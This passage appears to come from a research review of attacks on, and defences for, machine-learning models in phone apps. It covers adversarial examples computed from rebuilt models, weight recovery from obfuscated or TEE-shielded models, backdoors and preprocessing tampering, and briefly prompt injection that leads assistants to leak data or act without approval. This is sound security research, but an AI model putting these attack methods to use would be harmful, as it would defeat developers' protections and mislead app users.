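The size of the change mattered more. On Fresh Fruits, the best attack algorithm succeeded 34% of the time when each colour value could change by up to 4 out of 255, and 71% of the time when it could change by up to 20. Cao and colleagues judged that people could notice changes of 16 or more. ASTM found 78 vulnerable models with the limit set at 16, but the comparison on ten apps used a limit of 12.

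Cao and colleagues averaged 67% despite allowing much larger changes than Zhou and colleagues, who achieved 99% with rebuilt models. With the same assumptions about scale and picture size as before, changing every colour value by 12 out of 255 gives a distance of about 18, compared with 1.0 for the rebuilt models. The two studies used different sets of apps and different algorithms, so the exact gap is uncertain.

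Cao and colleagues say their method works only on apps with unobfuscated code, because they had to find where the app calls its model. Obfuscation is probably less of a barrier now, since renamed code did not stop DeMistify.

### What AdvDroid added

Deng and colleagues combined several of these steps in a tool called AdvDroid. They searched 62,583 apps and found 960 models, 245 of them distinct. Existing attacks worked directly on 16 of the 245 (6.53%). With AdvDroid, the number rose to 116 (47.35%). They counted a model as defeated only if an attack worked on at least 80% of the test pictures, which is stricter than ASTM's 60%.

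Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to better knowledge of each model's inputs and outputs, not to stronger attack algorithms. AdvDroid traces an app's code to learn what kind of data the model takes and how the app prepares it. It also looks for a label file, which accompanied about half of the 960 models. For the rest, it searches the code for clues and checks candidate labels with public pictures. For example, if nearly all the pictures that produce an output show bananas, AdvDroid labels that output "banana".

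AdvDroid uses gradients when the framework supplies them. Otherwise, it either trains a surrogate based on ResNet152, a large public network, or uses one of two methods that query the model repeatedly. Deng and colleagues attacked TFLite models without gradients because they thought the models could not be converted. TFLite accounted for 128 of the 245 distinct models, so more than half were tested with weaker attacks than a converter like REOM might now allow. Attacks without gradients also took longer, averaging 69 minutes per model compared with 10 for attacks with gradients.

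The 47.35% is therefore probably lower than the share of models an attacker could defeat today. The total also includes sound and text models, although the attacks covered only image classification and object detection. Deng and colleagues found that quantization offers some protection, with attack success rates generally 5% to 10% lower on quantized models than on unquantized versions.

### Using the Android version to attack an iPhone app

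Many iPhone apps use Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on its devices. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) could read the structure of a Core ML model but not its weights. But developers often release the same app for Android, sometimes with the same model. The researchers rebuilt the Android copy in PyTorch, used it to compute adversarial examples and tried them on the iPhone model.

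Hu and colleagues collected 2,907 iPhone apps and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. Of these models, 332 (17.63%) were identical to one in the app's Android version. They use this figure to show how widespread the risk is, but 270 of the 332 had the same format on both systems, so an attacker wouldn't need to go through Android. Only 62 were in TFLite format on Android and Core ML on the iPhone, which is 3% of all the models and at most about a tenth of those in Core ML. These shares may be too high for iPhone apps in general, because the researchers deliberately included 390 apps whose Android versions contained models.

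The researchers tested ten Core ML models, with ten algorithms and ten pictures per model. An attack counted only if three doctoral students agreed that the change was hard to notice. The average success rate was 72% on the Android models and 70% on the iPhone models, though the paper's introduction gives 75% for the iPhone. On the eight iPhone models for which the researchers could find a similar public network, the older attack using that network averaged about 35%, and the new attack averaged 69%.

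The attack worked even when the copies didn't match exactly. In Merlin, a bird identification app, the Android model was version 17 and the iPhone model was version 18. The attack succeeded 78% of the time on the Android model and 76% on the iPhone model. The researchers also fooled two finished iPhone apps. One misclassified a man as a woman, and the other identified an Australian magpie as a satin bowerbird.

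### Changing the preprocessing instead

An attacker who can alter the app doesn't need an adversarial example. *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an attack on preprocessing code in one real app. The attack leaves the model file unchanged, so checking the file for changes would not reveal it.

ASTM's example of the wrongly resized picture shows that a model may depend on exact preprocessing, which is why this can work. Wu and colleagues also found a face app that arranged colour values in a different order from most other apps, and its model would have failed with the usual order. But the attacker has to get the altered app onto the victim's phone, while an adversarial example works on the official app. If the altered code spoils every picture, users may also soon notice that the app no longer works properly.

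### What the attacker needs to know about structure and tuning

| Approach | Knowledge of structure | Knowledge of tuning | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model | Read from the file | None, because the file contains the tuned weights | A readable file with operations that the converter supports |
| Training on the model's answers | None | None | A way to query the model, and suitable pictures |
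| Using the Android version | Read from the Android file | None, because the Android file contains the tuned weights | The same or nearly the same model in a readable Android file |
| Changing the preprocessing | None | None | An altered app on the victim's phone |

None of these studies compares feature extraction with fine-tuning. For a rebuilt model, the choice shouldn't affect how well the attack transfers, because the attacker computes the input changes from the app's own weights. Tuning could still make the model easier or harder to fool. At a distance of 0.01, the attack success rate with rebuilt models ranged from 0.6% to 89%, so apps differ in robustness even when the attacker has the correct gradients.

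A surrogate trained on the victim's outputs is less certain to resemble it. Cao and colleagues advise developers to design their own models and train them on private data, which should make imitation harder, but they didn't test this. Results for the Fresh Fruits model suggest that heavy retraining alone gives limited protection. Of the ten models in the 2021 study, it had the least in common with its public network, but VGG surrogates trained on its outputs still fooled it about half the time.

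An attacker with a readable TFLite file therefore has little reason to look for a matching public network or train a surrogate. Surrogates remain useful for models in formats that nobody has learned to convert. Deng and colleagues found only eight distinct models that ran on closed commercial software, but because apps often reused them, they made up 238 of the 960 model copies.

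## How protections fare and how practical the attacks are

To rebuild an app's model, an attacker needs a file that ordinary tools can read. Obfuscation makes the file unreadable to those tools but still usable by the app. Developers can also tie a model to one app, run it in isolated hardware, or mark it so that they can recognise a stolen copy. These measures help against adversarial examples only by making the examples harder to compute, not by making the model itself harder to fool.

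### Hiding the structure and weights

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that rewrites both the model file and the software library that runs it. (Mingyi Zhou also led the work on REOM, the converter that rebuilds app models.) ModelObfuscator makes five changes:

- It replaces each layer's type, such as "Conv2D", with a random word, such as "Tozwyu".
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code.
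- It writes false dimensions into the file.
- It adds connections that the library ignores.
- It adds layers that have no effect on the result.

The custom library contains matching code for every random word, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before.

The researchers tested ten image models, two of them from real apps. Three public converters could each process nine or ten of the original models but none of the obfuscated ones. REOM should also fail on the obfuscated models, because it needs another tool to produce an ONNX file first. The matching step of Huang and Chen's 2022 attack found the right public network for eight of the original models but none of the obfuscated ones. Moving the weights was the only change that hindered this step on its own, reducing the matches from eight to two.

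With 20 added layers and 20 added connections, obfuscation increased processing time by about 1% and memory use by 20%, and the structural similarity between the original and obfuscated models was 0.74. The similarity fell to 0.67 with 30 of each, and memory use rose by about 32% in tests with 30 added layers. Obfuscation also made the app package 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger, because every renamed layer needs its own code in the library. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues lists this size increase and the 1% and 20% figures beside the 0.67 similarity, although the time and memory figures came from the tests with 20 added layers and connections.

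Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't stop attacks that only query the model, such as training a surrogate on its outputs. It also wouldn't stop someone from copying the file and the library together, or from running the model inside its own app as DeMistify does.

A later tool from the same group, described in *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024), replaces the model file with program code that does the same calculations, which developers can then protect with established methods for code. But few developers seem to have obfuscated their models. In their 2023 study of iPhone apps, Hu and colleagues found that 10.63% of the models were obfuscated.

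### Recording the weights while the model runs

A phone needs the correct weights to run a model, however well the developer hides them. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this to defeat ModelObfuscator. Its tool, DLModelExplorer, adds monitoring code to a program as it runs (dynamic instrumentation) and records each layer's weights when the library loads them. To find the decoy layers that ModelObfuscator added, the tool makes one layer at a time pass its input on unchanged and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

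DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model. It uses Pin, a monitoring program for Intel-type processors, so the researchers probably ran this test on a workstation rather than a phone.

They then developed DynaMO, which changes the weights that the library uses in the calculation. DynaMO multiplies one layer's weights by a secret number a and divides a later layer's weights by the same number:

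$$W_2 W_1 x = \left(\tfrac{1}{a} W_2\right)\left(a W_1\right) x$$

Suppose two layers have one weight each, 2 and 3. An input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30. If a is 0.5, the weights become 1 and 6, and the same input becomes 5 and then 30. The output is unchanged, but an attacker who records the weights gets two wrong numbers.

Many phone models make this harder by limiting the values between layers to a range from 0 to 6. DynaMO therefore chooses a scaling factor a between 0 and 1 and applies the limit again after reversing the scaling. With a = 0.5, a value of 8 becomes 4, which passes the first limit unchanged. Reversing the scaling restores it to 8, and the second limit cuts it to 6, as in the original model.

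The researchers tested DLModelExplorer on the same ten models with each protection:

| What DLModelExplorer got right | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Types of layer | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Real layers and decoys told apart | 99.89% | 60.04% |

On a Xiaomi phone, DynaMO added about 1% to the processing time and 28% to memory use. Zhou and colleagues call the memory cost negligible, but they compare DynaMO with ModelObfuscator, which already used 25% more memory than the unprotected models in this test.

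The drop to 52.52% may overstate the gain in security, because the test counts a weight as recovered only if it almost equals the original, and an attacker may not need the original weights. In the example, a copy with the weights 1 and 6 gives the same answers as one with 2 and 3, so its gradients would also be right for computing adversarial examples.

The results for layer types also probably understate how well the attack worked. For the fruit model, both lower figures in the DynaMO column were 52.54%. This fits a model with 31 real layers that the tool identified correctly, plus 28 decoys that it mistook for real layers. In DynaMO, some of these decoys do the scaling, so a complete copy would have to include them. The paper doesn't test whether an attacker could assemble a working model from the recorded parts.

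According to Huang and colleagues, any obfuscated model still has to compute the original function when the app runs it, so an attacker who controls the phone can always observe something useful.

### Tying a model to its app

*MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang, 2021), by three researchers who had also worked on DeepPayload, makes the app and the model check each other. It alters selected layers of the model so that they work only with a key, which the app computes from information in its digital signature. If a thief moves the model to another app, the key is wrong and the model's answers are useless. When the original app starts, it compares the model's hash with the expected one and stops if they differ.

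According to the July survey, MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. Most failures involved models or operations MMGuard didn't support. Loading the model took 50% to 69% longer, an average of 449 milliseconds, but users would notice this only at start-up.

The app has to compute the key and check the hash on the attacker's phone. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can study this code, change it or monitor it as it runs. The key also does not protect against someone who uses the model inside the genuine app, where the key is correct.

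### Running a model in isolated hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this weakness because even someone who controls the phone's operating system can't normally read the TEE's memory. On phones with Arm processors, the usual TEE is TrustZone. The app stores the model encrypted, and the phone decrypts it only inside the TEE.

Running a model inside a TEE is difficult because a TEE usually has little memory and no access to the chips that speed up neural networks. *ASGARD* (2025) notes that earlier systems running a whole model inside TrustZone either used only the main processor or required major changes to the chip makers' closed software.

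*TZ-LLM* uses such changes to run an entire language model inside TrustZone. Keeping the weights in protected memory all the time would leave less memory for other apps, but loading and decrypting them for every request would cause delays. TZ-LLM therefore expands the protected memory as needed and loads weights while the computation runs. A small driver inside the TEE also lets it use the phone's neural processing unit, a chip designed for neural network arithmetic.

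Compared with an unprotected model, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to start its answer and generated the rest 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These delays seem acceptable for a chat assistant, but few app developers could build such a system. Huang and colleagues consider the lack of a widely adopted, ready-made system the main obstacle to using TEEs.

In *LoRO* (2025), shielding a language model with a TEE made it 112 times slower, a much larger slowdown than TZ-LLM's. TZ-LLM's access to a fast chip probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies also used different models and devices. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art language model inside a TEE, and describes partial shielding as the mainstream solution.

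### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

In partial shielding, the TEE handles the light calculations and sends the heavy ones to a graphics processor (GPU) outside. The attacker can read the GPU's memory, so the TEE disguises the weights before sending them and corrects the results afterwards. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a weakness that many of these disguises share.

A row of weights is a vector, with a length and a direction. A disguise that shuffles the rows and multiplies each by a secret number changes their order and lengths but not their directions. If the developer adapted a public model, most rows still point in nearly the same direction as the corresponding rows in the public model.

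For example, a public model might have the rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), and tuning might change the first to (3.1, 3.9). After multiplication by 2, the GPU holds (6.2, 7.8). The direction of this row differs by less than 2 degrees from that of (3, 4) but by about 88 degrees from that of (4, −3), so the attacker can match it to the first public row. Dividing it by the ratio of its length to the length of (3, 4) gives about (3.11, 3.91), which is close to the private weights.

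The ArrowMatch attack compares directions in this way to recover private weights. In principle, more extensive tuning should make the matching harder, because the directions of the private weights would differ more from the public ones. Comparing directions might also undo DynaMO's scaling in an app model derived from a public network, because multiplying a whole layer by one number leaves every direction unchanged. Neither paper tests this.

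To counter their own attack, Wang and colleagues developed ArrowCloak, which gives each arrow a random direction before it leaves the TEE. According to the July survey, this increased the difference in direction between the disguised and public weights more than 900-fold. ArrowCloak added 46% overhead to partial shielding without a disguise, and correcting the results inside the TEE took 40.7% of the running time. Even so, the total overhead was 2.83 times lower than for shielding the whole model. The researchers measured this on a device with Intel's SGX, a TEE for computers and servers, so the overhead could be quite different on a phone.

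Xiong, Sun and colleagues later found a statistical weakness in existing protections and used it for a new attack. Their defence, LoRO, hides a layer's weights W by adding a mask of other numbers, M. The GPU computes (W + M)x for an input x, and the TEE subtracts Mx to recover Wx. Computing Mx normally takes as much work as the original layer. LoRO builds M from two much smaller tables, A and B, so the TEE can compute A(Bx) instead. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, tables 8 numbers wide would reduce the multiplications from about 16.8 million to 65,536. With LoRO, the model took 1.49 times as long to run as it did without protection.

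*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) still described existing disguises as either slow or insecure, and proposed another scheme.

### Marking a model to prove ownership

A watermark can help an owner prove that someone else is using their model, though it doesn't prevent theft. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a watermark to models that developers have already released. Like TYPHON, it changes selected weights in a writable copy of the model, without training. The owner can later send chosen inputs to a suspicious app and check whether its answers show the watermark.

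THEMIS succeeded with 327 of the 403 apps the researchers tried (81.14%). It failed when an app resisted repackaging or decrypted its model in an unknown way. Developers who mark their own models before release wouldn't face either obstacle, so the method would probably work for them more often.

The watermark worked more than 80% of the time. But according to the July survey, the model's accuracy could fall by up to 12.76% if THEMIS had no label data. A developer would normally have the labels, so this loss mainly affects outsiders. According to the survey, a thief might also disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles its inputs and outputs.

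### Why two reviews disagree about adversarial attacks

Two reviews from 2026 differ on whether these protections cover adversarial attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, from May, found no defence paper that explicitly addresses adversarial attacks. In July, Huang and colleagues listed ModelObfuscator, DynaMO and the tool that replaces models with code as defences against these attacks. The May review covers the same three tools but lists them under intellectual property theft.

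The reviews differ in scope and in how they classify papers:

| | May review | July survey |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Phones, sensors and other small devices | Phones |
| Selection | Database search with fixed criteria, 2019 to 2025 | Representative works |
| Classification | Main purpose or technique of each paper | All attacks that a defence hinders |

For the tools that both the May review and the July survey include, the two disagree more because of how they classify tools than because of their scope. ModelObfuscator prevented the matching step of Huang and Chen's attack and stopped existing tools from computing gradients, so it hinders adversarial attacks, as the July survey states. But an adversarial example computed in another way should fool the obfuscated model just as often as the original, because both models give the same answers. In that sense, the May review is right that the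 tools don't address the problem directly.

The May review started with 260 publications and kept 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. Four of the attack papers (24%) concern intellectual property. By the review's count, so do 27 of the defence papers (61%), although it gives this share as half in the abstract and two thirds in the conclusion.

Six of the 17 attack papers are in the adversarial category, though two seem to be versions of the same study by Cao and colleagues. The review files REOM and REDLC under intellectual property because their main contribution is rebuilding models, but both then used the rebuilt models for adversarial attacks. With these two included, about half of the attack papers involve adversarial examples. REDLC, which works on compiled models, recovered 18 models with 99% accuracy.

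The lack of matching defences is also partly due to the review's search, which required phrases such as "on-device model" or "mobile AI" and so would miss general research on making image classifiers more robust. The review itself mentions that an earlier survey found adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples, workable as a defence even on very small devices. An app developer could use such a method before converting the model. The review therefore identifies a gap in research on phones and similar devices, which doesn't mean that no defence exists.

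### Whether a copied model helps against other people

Huang and colleagues argue that many published attacks are less practical than they look. Anyone can study a model on their own phone, but to use an adversarial example against someone else, an attacker has to alter the victim's input, such as what they photograph, or get a rebuilt app onto their phone. The survey describes both as impractical and detectable once an app is in use.

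Yujin Huang, the survey's first author, wrote or co-wrote 6 of the 21 attack studies it classifies, including TYPHON. The criticism therefore applies to much of his own work, which makes it more credible. But he also has an interest in how the survey ranks the attacks. The survey calls TYPHON "the first practical adversarial weight attack" on such models, and THEMIS is the only watermarking tool it covers.

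The argument that these attacks are impractical is strongest for small digital changes to a picture, and most of the success rates for adversarial examples come from tests of such changes. Huang and Chen's attack worked on 38 of 53 apps, but the researchers supplied the altered pictures themselves. In ordinary use, the picture goes straight from the camera to the model, and an attacker has no chance to alter it.

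Users' control over an app's input protects them less against attacks that use physical objects, because they decide where to point the camera but don't control what is in front of it. Li and colleagues' backdoor responded to real objects, but the victim would need to have the altered model. Wu and colleagues misled official apps after preparing the scene with a patterned tablecloth or with tape on a road.

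The argument doesn't apply when the attacker is also the user, as in model theft. Sun and colleagues raised the possibility of loan fraud, where the applicant would also control both the phone and the face in front of the camera. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an attacker can control the input to apps that verify users' identity or assess evidence they submit.

Attackers who alter an app must also get people to install the altered copy, which is hard but sometimes possible. According to the May review, a 2023 study attacked 320 apps that use ML Kit, Google's machine-learning software for apps, by changing their preprocessing code, and succeeded with 81.56% of them. This result and the test of DeepPayload on 116 apps show that many apps can be altered, but not whether anyone would install the altered copies. The May review notes that people often download apps from unofficial stores,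 where such copies could circulate. The quantization backdoor doesn't require distributing an altered app, but the attacker has to persuade a developer to use the compromised model.

Differences between phones can also limit an attack. In *Energy-latency Attacks*, a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues trained models to waste power while remaining accurate. The May review gives the increase in battery use as 14% to 21% in its text and 25% in a table. Some phone chips save energy by skipping zeros in a calculation, and the attack leaves them fewer zeros to skip. A chip that doesn't skip zeros would be largely unaffected. The attacker also has to influence the training, so having a copy of the finished model isn't enough.

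### Which findings extend to generative models

Most findings so far come from image classifiers. The May review found only five defence papers on language models, all from 2024 or 2025.

The findings on theft apply most directly to language models, because a phone has to store or load their weights just as it does a classifier's. ArrowMatch shows that partial protection can fail. Many language models for phones, including Google's Gemma, are free to download, so a thief gains only what the app's developer has added.

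Developers often add this as adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the public model stays frozen. As with feature extraction, most of the finished model is then public. A common defence keeps all the adapters in a TEE, but *AegisGuard* reports that this causes long delays because data must keep moving in and out. It therefore protects only the adapters that would help a thief most. Another system, *AttestLLM* (2025), uses a watermark and a TEE to check that a device is running the genuine model. Its developers tested it on Llama, Qwen and Phi models.

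An attacker who can read a phone's memory might reconstruct a user's private conversation with a language model from the intermediate values the model stores as it runs. TZ-LLM protects these values along with the weights. Research on image classifiers has focused much more on protecting the developer's model than the user's data.

The success rates for adversarial pictures don't apply to text, because FGSM changes every colour value by a tiny amount, which can't be done to words. It is also uncertain whether the backdoor results apply to language models. DeepPayload replaces a classifier's scores with one fixed output, whereas a language model produces its answer piece by piece. Quantization backdoors depend on rounding, which phone versions of language models also use, but Ma and colleagues tested these backdoors only on small pictures.

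Huang and colleagues name other threats to generative models, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Prompt injection also weakens their argument about who controls the input, because a user normally chooses what to photograph, but an assistant that reads messages and other apps' content takes in text written by strangers. The survey warns that such text could lead an assistant to leak private data or take unapproved actions, even though the model file is unchanged.
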